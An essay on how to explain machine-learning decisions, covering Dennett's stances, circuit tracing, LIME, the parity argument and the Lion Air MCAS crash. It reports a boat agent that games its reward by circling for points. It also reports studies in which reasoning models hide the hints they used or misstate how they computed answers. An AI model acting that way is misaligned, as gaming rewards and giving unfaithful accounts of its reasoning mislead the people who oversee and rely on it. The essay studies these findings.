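However, the researchers explained the behaviour by the system's training only after it had occurred. Knowing the objective was not enough to predict the behaviour. They knew before the run that the score counted targets, but they still expected a race because they had not seen what the layout of the targets made possible.

An intentional explanation, that the boat wanted points, competes with the explanations by purpose and by training. OpenAI similarly describes the agent as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". An agent that wants points and knows about the lagoon will circle in it, so the intentional explanation predicts better than the explanation by purpose. It makes the same prediction about the lagoon as the explanation by training, but is shorter.

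To be useful, an intentional explanation would have to predict something more, but its further predictions are uncertain. The boat may pursue points, or targets, or it may only have learned a way of steering that suits this lagoon. An experimenter could move the targets to the other side of the water and see whether the boat follows them, but OpenAI's post describes no such test. *Making the "stance" explicit*, an online essay on Dennett's stances, discusses a warning from the researcher Alex Turner that training selects strategies that bring high reward, but the resulting agent does not necessarily have reward as its goal, or any goal at all.

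### Functions and goals acquired in training

Biologists explain the heart by saying it is for pumping blood, though nobody designed it. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, a part's function is whatever effect caused natural selection to keep parts of that kind. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends this view to trained systems, arguing that training can also give a part a function because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't.

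Something can persist because of an effect without that effect being its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning them isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who limits functions of this kind to those that arise from a few processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. On this account, the labels gave the bank's inner unit its function, whatever the bank intended. That function is to help pick out people who will go 90 days without paying, including people whose letters went astray.

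Butlin thinks that most classifiers, like hearts, have functions but no goals. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency. A bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them palatable learns to peck when its visual system is in a state that correlates with red pellets. Dretske says that this state represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action, because the correlation is part of the reason the bird learned to peck. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets the same condition but doesn't seem to pursue any goals. Training links a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas to the output "panda", and it does so because of that correlation.

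What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is training that takes account of what its outputs lead to. Each picture comes with its correct label, and the answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the output changes the next input, and an action that earns nothing now may be necessary for a large reward later. Butlin's main example, a system that learned Atari games, used a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in situation *s*, and after each step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

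*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose the boat learned in this way. At the mouth of the lagoon it can go straight on for 1 point and nothing afterwards, or turn in for no points and reach a place where the next move earns 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update corrects half the error. When the boat first earns the 10 points, the estimate for that last move rises to 5. The next time it turns in, the error for turning is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so the estimate for turning rises to 2.25. That already exceeds the 1 point available for going straight on, and with repetition it approaches 9. The boat now turns in because of what turning in leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he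 holds that a system has goals only if its behaviour was produced by a learning process sensitive to how actions lead to outcomes.

The bank's model fails this condition because its training doesn't take into account how its refusals change which loans appear in next year's records. Butlin also excludes language models that have learned only to predict the next word, because during that training their outputs don't affect their later inputs.

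This account faces a hard case if engineers record the boat's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce them. The two boats would behave alike, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent. Dennett's test is based on behaviour, so it can't distinguish them. Their different histories don't matter for predicting the next lap, but they do matter for explaining why each boat turns into the lagoon. The original turns because turning led to points, while the copy turns because it was trained to reproduce the original's moves.

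Butlin's result supports "it wanted points" less than it may seem to. He says that his account doesn't describe what it is to have a goal in mind. In his sense, the boat's goal is a standard, supplied by its history of learning, that its moves can meet or miss. The boat can have such a goal without any belief about the lagoon, so attributing that goal to it is closer to explaining its behaviour by its training than to taking the intentional stance.

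### Is a design explanation always available?

In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021, in print 2022), a reply to Zerilli and colleagues, Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that people can explain the outcomes of even proper black boxes "on the design level". They don't separate the three senses. Their examples of design details include a network's nodes and hidden layers, and an aircraft system's reliance on a single sensor.

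A design explanation of a trained system is safest when it cites the system's purpose, because people build these systems for something and can usually say what. But the purpose is the same for every decision the system makes, so it can't explain why one applicant got a loan and another didn't. Anyone with the data and the records can also explain the system's behaviour by its training. This accounts for tendencies, such as harsh treatment of people who move house, but it is much weaker on single cases. If a network labels a photograph of a wolf as DOG, the fact that it learned from labelled photographs of dogs is relevant, but the same fact would have explained the correct answer.

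Explaining a single outcome requires describing the mechanism that produced it, which is hard to do when the system is opaque. We can still describe the system's layers and nodes, but this doesn't tell us what any part contributes to the output. Günther and Kasirzadeh are therefore right that we can still say something about an opaque system at the design level, but they have not shown that this explains particular decisions.

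Eleni Angelou, in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, is more sceptical about design explanations, at least for large language models. She argues that neither the design stance nor the physical stance is enough to explain and predict these models, because their outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a person's. Someone who wants help from a chatbot gains very little by thinking of it as graphics cards and network layers, and there is no programmer's plan to consult.

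A commenter replied that this overlooks the strongest version of the design stance, which treats the training process as the designer, much as biologists treat evolution. The reply seems right, and this version helps in cases where the intentional stance misleads. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with three more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Someone who remembers how the model was trained will expect this, even though a helpful conversation partner wouldn't do it. Angelou herself relies on the training when she says that a model gets its "beliefs" from its training data and that, broadly speaking, its goal is to model text.

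Her point about usefulness is still partly right, because a user can't predict from the training objective how the model will answer a question about tax law. *Making the “stance” explicit* criticizes the phrase "just a text predictor" on similar grounds. The phrase correctly describes what developers trained the model to do, but the word "just" implies that no other explanation is worth having.

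### Marr's two types of theory

Whether people can explain such a model by its mechanism depends partly on whether a readable account of that mechanism exists. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew a relevant distinction between two types of theory. A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what has to be computed, and why, separately from any method of computing it. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, has such a theory, and engineers can carry it out with a serial program or with lenses and light. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if its solution consists of many processes acting at once "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

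Marr's candidate was protein folding. At each moment only a few of the forces on the chain matter, but those few are decisive, and they change as the chain moves. A simplified theory has to leave out some forces, so it will fail if most forces are crucial at some stage. Marr regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum.

Zerilli classes deep networks as Type 2 systems because they are tractable but not intelligible. This stretches the term, which Marr used to classify problems rather than systems. A network trained to compute Fourier transforms might have unreadable weights, but the problem it solves would still have a Type 1 theory. Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that none exists, since the crucial decisions in a large program can be hidden among many minor ones. So a network's present opacity is weak evidence that nobody will ever find a readable account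 of it.

Marr also warned that a theory can predict most of what a system does and still misdescribe how the system does it. His example was Bela Julesz's proposal that people can tell two textures apart only if simple statistics of their brightness differ. This clean theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differed in this way and still looked the same. Marr thought the real explanation was an untidy collection of grouping processes.

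### Tracing computations inside a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by what their parts compute. They look for circuits, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines as sets of components and interactions that support a specific computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for drawing a circuit for one prompt at a time.

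The method works around the problem that single units tend to compute nameless blends. The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks of ordinary units inside a language model, using a far larger stock of features of which only a few are active at once. With the transcoder in place of those blocks, they had a "replacement model" that people can read more easily. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph with nodes for the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. The weight of the arrow from a feature *s* to a later node *t* is

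*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*

where *a*ₛ is how strongly *s* is active and *w* is its linear influence on *t*. A feature with an activation of 4 and an influence of 0.5 thus contributes 2.

The transcoder is an imperfect copy. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed to keep the graph tied to the original model. The added part corrects the numbers but has no interpretation.

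Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph showed an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, led to Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports. A direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that change.

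This explains a single output by its mechanism, which an account of the system's purpose and training could not do. The researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next word, or piece of a word, as the original model on only half of the prompts. Anthropic adds that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

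The artefacts can be systematic. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* built a toy model whose true computation was known and found that the transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The resulting graph matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps that produced it, which is the danger Marr saw in Julesz's theory. Training the transcoder to keep few features active, as is usual, encourages this error. The Dallas result still stands, because a bias towards hiding intermediate steps would not add a false one such as Texas. But a graph without intermediate steps is poor evidence that the model takes none.

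Research in 2026 has tried to reduce the labour required. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features, which is the slow part of the work, and *ADAG* (2026) also generates descriptions of the graphs automatically. *ADAG* cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of a model's own units can be about as sparse as circuits made of learned features. If that holds widely, researchers may not need a stand-in model, which introduces errors.

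Making labels easier to produce doesn't help if every prompt needs its own explanation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied a simple task in which a model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia, a different model family, it depended on small changes of wording. Across languages, the circuits shared components but passed different signals between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had found similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, so how far a traced mechanism generalises may vary with the model, the task and the method. Where it generalises poorly, tracing one decision will not explain the next, and the full account of a task becomes a long list of cases, close to Marr's Type 2.

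## The case for explaining algorithmic decisions by reasons

A circuit diagram is of little use to a prisoner who wants to know why a risk score counted against him, because it takes hours to read and may not apply to the next case. Zerilli and colleagues argue in their 2019 article that he shouldn't need one, since the kind of reasons people give one another are enough.

### The parity argument

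The argument has four premises:

1. People justify their decisions by giving reasons, which cite beliefs and desires.
2. These reasons don't reveal the processes in the brain that produced the decision, and nobody requires them to.
3. Algorithms now do some of the same jobs as people, and how much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
4. Explanations similar to human reasons are available for algorithms.

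If all four are true, such explanations should be enough for algorithms, and anyone who insists on seeing an algorithm's inner workings is applying a double standard.

Zerilli and colleagues illustrate how people give reasons with the example of Mary, who stays home one Saturday night because she spent too much the week before and is saving for a house. Someone who asks why she stayed in wants to hear these reasons. A list of her brain states would be longer and less useful, and Mary couldn't provide one anyway. Zerilli and colleagues think a judge's reasons for a sentence have the same form but involve more beliefs. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions and dispute only the form it should take.

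They also answer some objections to treating people and machines alike. One is that a single algorithm can rule on millions of people, but they point out that a supreme court's decision also binds a whole country, and say the higher stakes call for more transparency in both cases. Another is that nobody can punish an algorithm for a bad decision. They reply that machines don't need incentives to behave well because nobody can give them incentives to behave badly. This reply was too hasty even in 2019, since the score in CoastRunners had already given OpenAI's boat an incentive to go round in circles. They do accept that a stricter standard for algorithms would probably be fair in one case, if algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

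To show that suitable explanations exist, Zerilli and colleagues borrow examples from Reuben Binns and colleagues, who drafted messages that a car insurer might send to a driver. One message lists the factors that raised or lowered her estimated risk of an accident. In another, the insurer tells her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. Both messages are short, and she can act on them. Neither attributes a belief or a desire to the insurer's model, but Zerilli and colleagues count them as intentional explanations because they show how much each consideration weighed, as a judge's reasons do.

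Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque algorithms may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter. The opacity of human brains is stable and similar from person to person. Learned models are trained on different data for different goals, and they change quickly. Hill worries that their discrimination will take new forms and be hidden in new ways. This difference seems relevant. People who read a judge's reasons can fill in some of what she leaves out, because they know roughly how judges think and what tends to cause their mistakes. They lack this background knowledge about a new model, so they learn less from an equally short explanation of its decision.

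### How well do people know their own reasons?

Some of the evidence that people are opaque comes from the law. Zerilli and colleagues point out that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and that a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent. These practices show that courts tolerate incomplete explanations, but not that judges are mistaken about why they decided as they did.

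For that, the article cites a 2018 psychology review by McEwen and colleagues, which concluded that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, even though most of them try hard to be impartial. Later and larger bodies of evidence support at least the direction of the effect for jurors. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combined 98 results and found that coverage hostile to the defendant was associated with stronger beliefs in guilt, and favourable coverage with weaker ones. The University of South Florida describes an experiment with 96 mock juries, based on the real case of a babysitter charged with murdering a baby. Juries whose members had read only stories that undermined the prosecution acquitted every time, while those whose members had read only stories against the defendant convicted 38 per cent of the time.

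The size of the effect in real courtrooms is less certain. In Cal State Fullerton's *Pretrial Publicity Effect Is Limited*, Jon Bruschke notes that experiments leave a few weeks between the news story and the verdict, while real cases often take six months to two years, which gives jurors time to forget. He thinks several such features of the studies inflate the estimates. Even if he is right, a juror who sincerely says she considered only the evidence may be wrong, and the parity argument depends on this kind of opacity.

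Zerilli and colleagues also cite *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a famous experiment on 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter, who was a woman in half of the sessions and a man in the other half, asked each person to let them go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason, and some the empty reason that they had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a copier.

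| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, it worked no better than giving no reason.

The result has not held up well. Andrew Gelman (2024), a statistician, points out in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the groups were very small. For small favours, the gap of 33 percentage points between an empty reason and no reason amounts to five people and has a standard error of 14 points. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copiers, with 82, 42 and 96 people. People complied less often when the reason was within the speaker's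 control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it wasn't ("because I feel really sick"), which suggests they were listening to the content. The two studies that reused requests from the original experiment did not reproduce its result, though Folkes changed some of the wording, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which Gelman notes is a much weaker claim than the one people usually cite the experiment to support.

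Even a successful replication would not help the parity argument much. The experiment tests whether listeners examine the reasons they hear, not whether speakers know their own. Zerilli and colleagues use it to argue that committees don't necessarily reason better than individuals, because members may accept a justification whatever its quality. But the parity argument takes human explanations as its standard, and if people accept empty reasons, their satisfaction with those explanations is poor evidence that the explanations are good enough.

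A more direct test compares the reasons people give with the factors that influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes one in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. This supports the premise that people are opaque to themselves better than the copier experiment does, though choosing stockings is very different from writing a judgment that other lawyers will read.

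### Short explanations that predict

In his 2022 paper, Zerilli treats parity as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. He also argues, without relying on how people explain themselves, that an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is short and lets people predict what the system will do.

Zerilli's example of brevity is a town council that bans tall buildings. Residents would learn far more from a sentence saying that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed tall buildings would spoil them than from published scans of the members' brains during the vote. Zerilli then uses prediction to check that the stated factors really were at work. He asks for accuracy "significantly better than chance", and no worse than people achieve when they explain their own decisions to those affected. He admits that nobody may be able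 to measure how well human reasons predict human decisions, so the second requirement has no numerical threshold.

He applies this to a network that scores prisoners for parole, like the one with 80 inputs. Its beliefs, on his account, include the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it picked up in training. He supposes that these generalisations are roughly the following:

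- If the seriousness of the offence is above 8 on a scale of 10 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the number of episodes on the prisoner's record is above some limit, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

An 18-year-old first offender has committed a category 7 offence and behaved well. The first rule gives "low" because his offence category is not above 8 and his age is not above 21. The second also gives "low", since a first offender presumably falls under its limit, and the third gives "low" because he has behaved well. An observer can therefore predict a low score without knowing any of the weights.

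The example is easy because the three rules agree, which they do in only two of the eight possible combinations of results. A 30-year-old who committed a category 9 offence and has behaved well since is a high risk by the first rule and a low risk by the third, and the list gives no way to decide between them. The network would still produce a single score for him, and he is more likely than the 18-year-old to want it explained. Zerilli says in a footnote that such beliefs may hold only for particular decisions and may contradict the system's more general ones. He made up these rules for illustration, and says that extracting such beliefs is the main difficulty.

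As evidence that a few beliefs can explain much of a system's behaviour, he cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), who studied a commercial risk tool that uses up to 137 variables. He writes that the tool's behaviour was predictable from a person's age and number of previous convictions. But Dressel and Farid found that a model with only those two inputs predicted *reoffending* about as accurately as the tool did, with both right in roughly two cases out of three. That doesn't mean the model could predict the tool's scores. If each is wrong about 35 per cent of the time, but never about the same person, they disagree in about 70 per cent of cases. They surely agreed much more often than that, but equal accuracy doesn't establish it.

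Zerilli claims that knowing a tool's beliefs can be enough to judge its decision. For example, if someone learned that the tool linked high criminality with being Hispanic and with having a sibling convicted for union picketing, a lawyer could challenge the score on that basis without understanding anything else about the network.

### Rich beliefs and trivial desires

An intentional explanation also needs desires, and Zerilli concedes that a classifier has little that resembles them. A chess program has the goal of winning and a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 22 degrees, and each adjusts when something pushes it off course. A parole tool only reproduces the pattern of responses in its training data, and saying that its goal is to assign risk scores just restates what it does.

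He argues that such a desire still helps an observer predict behaviour. If a man believes that certain traits go with reoffending, an observer can't predict what he will do next without also knowing that he sits on a parole board and wants to assess prisoners accurately. He might also have an undisclosed connection to one of the prisoners, in which case his beliefs about reoffending would be a poor guide to his vote. A parole tool has no ulterior motives, so an observer can assume that it will act on its beliefs.

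The comparison shows why the desire matters for a person, who might have had a different one, but it is less clear that a desire matters for the tool. Someone who knows that the software outputs risk scores, and what raises or lowers them, can predict the next score without supposing that the software wants anything. Butlin's distinction between functions and goals fits better here, since the tool has a function from its training but no goal.

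Knowing a system's beliefs isn't always enough to judge its decisions. Zerilli discusses a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma tend to recover. The belief is simple and predicts well, but a doctor who acted on it might send asthmatic patients home, when they had recovered because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A reviewer can assess the decision only by learning about the hospitals that produced the records. Nobody knows the background to some odd correlations, and Zerilli accepts that even a detailed explanation of the system may then leave a reviewer unable to judge.

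### Wolves, huskies and snow

If nobody can read a network's generalisations from its weights, people need another way to find them. Zerilli relies on post hoc methods, which give a simplified account of an output after the fact. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*.

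LIME explains one output at a time and needs only the ability to run the model. For a photograph, the software divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with different patches greyed out. It runs each copy through the model and records the output. It then looks for a simple sum that imitates those outputs:

*g* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is grey. The software sets the weights to minimize the squared difference between *g* and the model's output, counting copies close to the original more heavily and keeping only a few patches in the sum. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

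Suppose that a photograph of a husky in snow has just two patches, the animal and the background, and that the model gives it a 90 per cent probability of being a wolf. With the background greyed out, the probability falls to 20 per cent. With the animal greyed out instead, it is still 85 per cent, and with both greyed out it is 15 per cent. The sum that fits all four results is

*g* = 0.15 + 0.05 × animal + 0.70 × background

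so the snow counts for 14 times as much as the dog.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with real photographs. They deliberately made a bad classifier by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, though Zerilli presents the experiment as a case in which LIME exposed a network that had overfitted its data. The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, labelling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

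Zerilli treats this as a pure case of intentional explanation, in which the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf, saw snow in the picture, and so concluded that the animal was a wolf. Since snow isn't a property of wolves, the reason is bad, and the explanation gives people all they need to reject it. The case also bears on Hill's worry. Hardly anyone would identify a dog by the ground behind it, so people checking for the usual human mistakes could easily miss this one, as more than half of the students did at first, but LIME found it without examining the network's internal workings.

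But the word "believed" adds nothing to the prediction. "Snow in the picture raises the wolf score" is just as short and predicts the same outputs, so attributing a belief doesn't meet Dennett's demand for extra predictive power. Zerilli can accept this, because he grants that an explanation without mental vocabulary will do just as well if it is short and accurate. That concession makes his thesis easier to defend, but it also means the thesis no longer depends on the intentional stance.

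### The dispute over fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin recommended readable models for high-stakes decisions because post hoc explanations of opaque models can't have perfect fidelity. An explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations are wrong in one case out of ten, a person who receives one can't tell whether hers is wrong.

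She also criticises saliency maps, which colour each part of an image according to how strongly it affects the output. In her example, a network labels a picture as a husky, and the map for that label looks almost the same as the map for "flute". Such a map shows which parts of the picture mattered, but not how the network used them.

Zerilli replies that people don't ask one another for perfectly faithful explanations, and that an idealised explanation is acceptable as long as it reliably tracks behaviour. He accepts that post hoc explanations can mislead, but denies that they do so because they are idealised. For instance, a model might use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in most data, but not race itself. An explanation that cites race would misdescribe the model, but Zerilli thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores, because it would reflect a real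 connection between the scores and race. He also concedes that local methods struggle when many features contribute about equally, since a short list of features then predicts badly and an accurate one is too long to be useful.

The bank's loan model refused the applicant only because she had both missed two payments and moved house. Suppose that 1,000 people resemble her in every other respect. Of these, 900 missed at most one payment, 60 missed two and moved, and 40 missed two and did not move. The model refuses only the 60. A post hoc explanation that gives the rule as "refuse anyone who missed two payments" agrees with the model in 960 cases, so its fidelity is 96 per cent. However, it wrongly predicts refusal for the 40 who did not move. It also omits the move from the explanation for every refused applicant, so she would never learn of a factor that she might have had good grounds to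 contest.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure here, since someone who predicted that the bank would accept everybody would be right 94 per cent of the time. A better test is to change one fact at a time in the refused applicant's case. If the bank leaves the two missed payments in her file and deletes the move, the model accepts her, which shows that the explanation should have mentioned the move. Zerilli's demand for prediction can include this test, because he wants an explanation to cite the factors that actually produced the decision. An explanation can therefore simplify without misleading, as Zerilli argues, but Rudin is right that a high fidelity score doesn't show whether an individual's explanation is sound.

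Rudin advises using a readable model instead, which avoids the problem wherever such a model is accurate enough. Dressel and Farid's result supports this advice for parole decisions, at least when the alternative is the tool they studied. If two facts about a person predict reoffending as well as that tool does with 137 variables, the parole board could use the two facts and explain each score in full. The advice is harder to follow for photographs or ordinary language, where people have not found short rules that work.

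### When the system states its own reasons

Zerilli gives another argument for trusting explanations of machine decisions. Predicting people from their stated beliefs and desires works only if they are truthful, and people sometimes lie. Supervised learning systems, he writes, are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". This is true of a parole tool because it outputs only a score, and any reasons for the score come from LIME or from a person. But a language model can write out its own reasons, and recent experiments have tested whether those reasons determined its answer.

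Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their working before they answer. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written working mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and R1 about 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model with a reward for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of the prompts, but in five of the six training set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models, which may score differently.

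Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared the reasons a model gave for its answers with the circuits that produced them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the total and another computed the last digit, 5. Asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another test, a user asked it to check a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and said they had got 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine. The circuit showed that it worked backwards from the user's 4 to choose 0.8 as the cosine, but its written answer presented the steps in the usual order. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also uses circuits to look for written reasoning that differs from the model's internal computation.

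Written reasoning is more informative when the task requires it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR reported that models almost always showed in their written reasoning when they had used such hints. Decoding a complicated clue without writing anything down is harder for a model than following a professor's opinion, which it can do without written steps.

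None of these results shows that a model intended to deceive anyone. The account of carrying the one probably reflects the many explanations of addition in the training text, none of which describes the model's own circuits. But even an unintentional error is a problem for Zerilli's argument if someone extends it to language models, because the argument requires that people can use stated reasons to predict what a system will do. A page of argument for answer A that never mentions the professor suggests that the model would also choose A without the hint. In the cases that Chen and colleagues counted, the model had chosen a different answer without the hint.

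A defender of parity could answer that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did no better, since they never mentioned the position of the stockings. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that both kinds of explanation can fail. Zerilli's criterion gives a better answer, because it doesn't require anyone to take a stated reason on trust. "It chose A because the professor did" is short, predicts what happens when the hint is removed, and is the kind of reason people give one another. The researchers found it by changing the input and watching the output, much as LIME does with patches of a photograph. A bank that let a language model refuse loans and write the letters explaining why would have to check those letters the same way, by changing the facts they cite and seeing whether the decision changes.

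## The argument from design faults

A bank can change the facts in an applicant's file to find out which of them affected its decision. That doesn't tell the bank why its system responds to those facts, or what to change in the system to make it stop. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people need this information after some failures, and that an intentional explanation can't provide it.

They call this the argument from determination. An algorithm's design and input together determine what it "believes". Several designs could produce the same "belief", and an intentional explanation can't distinguish between them because it leaves the design out. After a failure, however, it matters which design the algorithm had, since another might have prevented the harm. They conclude that people should get design explanations of at least some algorithmic decisions, and perhaps should prefer them. If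 so, Zerilli and colleagues were wrong in their 2019 article to rank explanations that resemble human reasons above explanations of a tool's architecture.

Both sides accept that there is a reason to make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can be. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people can often describe an algorithm's design more clearly than a brain's. They therefore defend a double standard, in which people by default demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans.

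### Lion Air Flight 610

Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX 8 with 189 people on board. They date it to 2017, but it happened on 29 October 2018, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which Boeing had added to reduce the nose's tendency to pitch up at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it is too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

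The day before the crash, an engineer replaced the left sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The cockpit displayed no warning that the sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to display one, but the software did so only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered this software error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

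On the next morning's flight, the captain's control column began to shake as the nose lifted off, the usual warning of a stall. After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time the crew, usually the captain, brought it back up with the electric trim switches, which interrupted MCAS, but it started again after five seconds if the measured angle was still high. The captain then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and within a minute the tail surface was almost at its nose-down limit. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force but could not hold the altitude.

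### What each stance leaves out

A physical explanation of the crash would show how the left sensor came to send a reading 21 degrees too high, but not why one wrong reading could bring down an aircraft with a second, working sensor.

A design explanation that cites the mechanism fills this gap. MCAS took the angle of attack from the sensor on one side of the aircraft, compared it with the threshold, and repeated its command after each reset. The mechanism also explains why pulling on the column didn't help. On other 737s, pulling back stops automatic trim from pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling. But the mechanism doesn't account for the sensor's reading, and a crew with only seconds to act could hardly use all the detail in the explanation.

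In Günther and Kasirzadeh's intentional explanation, the system falsely "believed" that the aeroplane was going up, "decided" to push the nose down, and so "decided" to crash. The last step doesn't follow, since a nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle has not decided to poison her patient. The sensor also doesn't measure whether the aircraft is climbing. A fairer version is that MCAS believed the wing was close to stalling, wanted to lower its angle, and kept trying because its belief never changed. This explanation is short and would have let the crew predict the next dive. They had no chance to use it because, according to KNKT, neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

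But the fairer version also requires knowledge of the design. An observer who knows that the aircraft has two sensors would expect a rational agent to check one against the other. To predict correctly, she has to learn that MCAS reads only one. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right about this, but they go too far when they say that intentional explanations cannot use such details. She can now add that MCAS relied on one witness and never consulted another who disagreed, which is a criticism people also make of judges.

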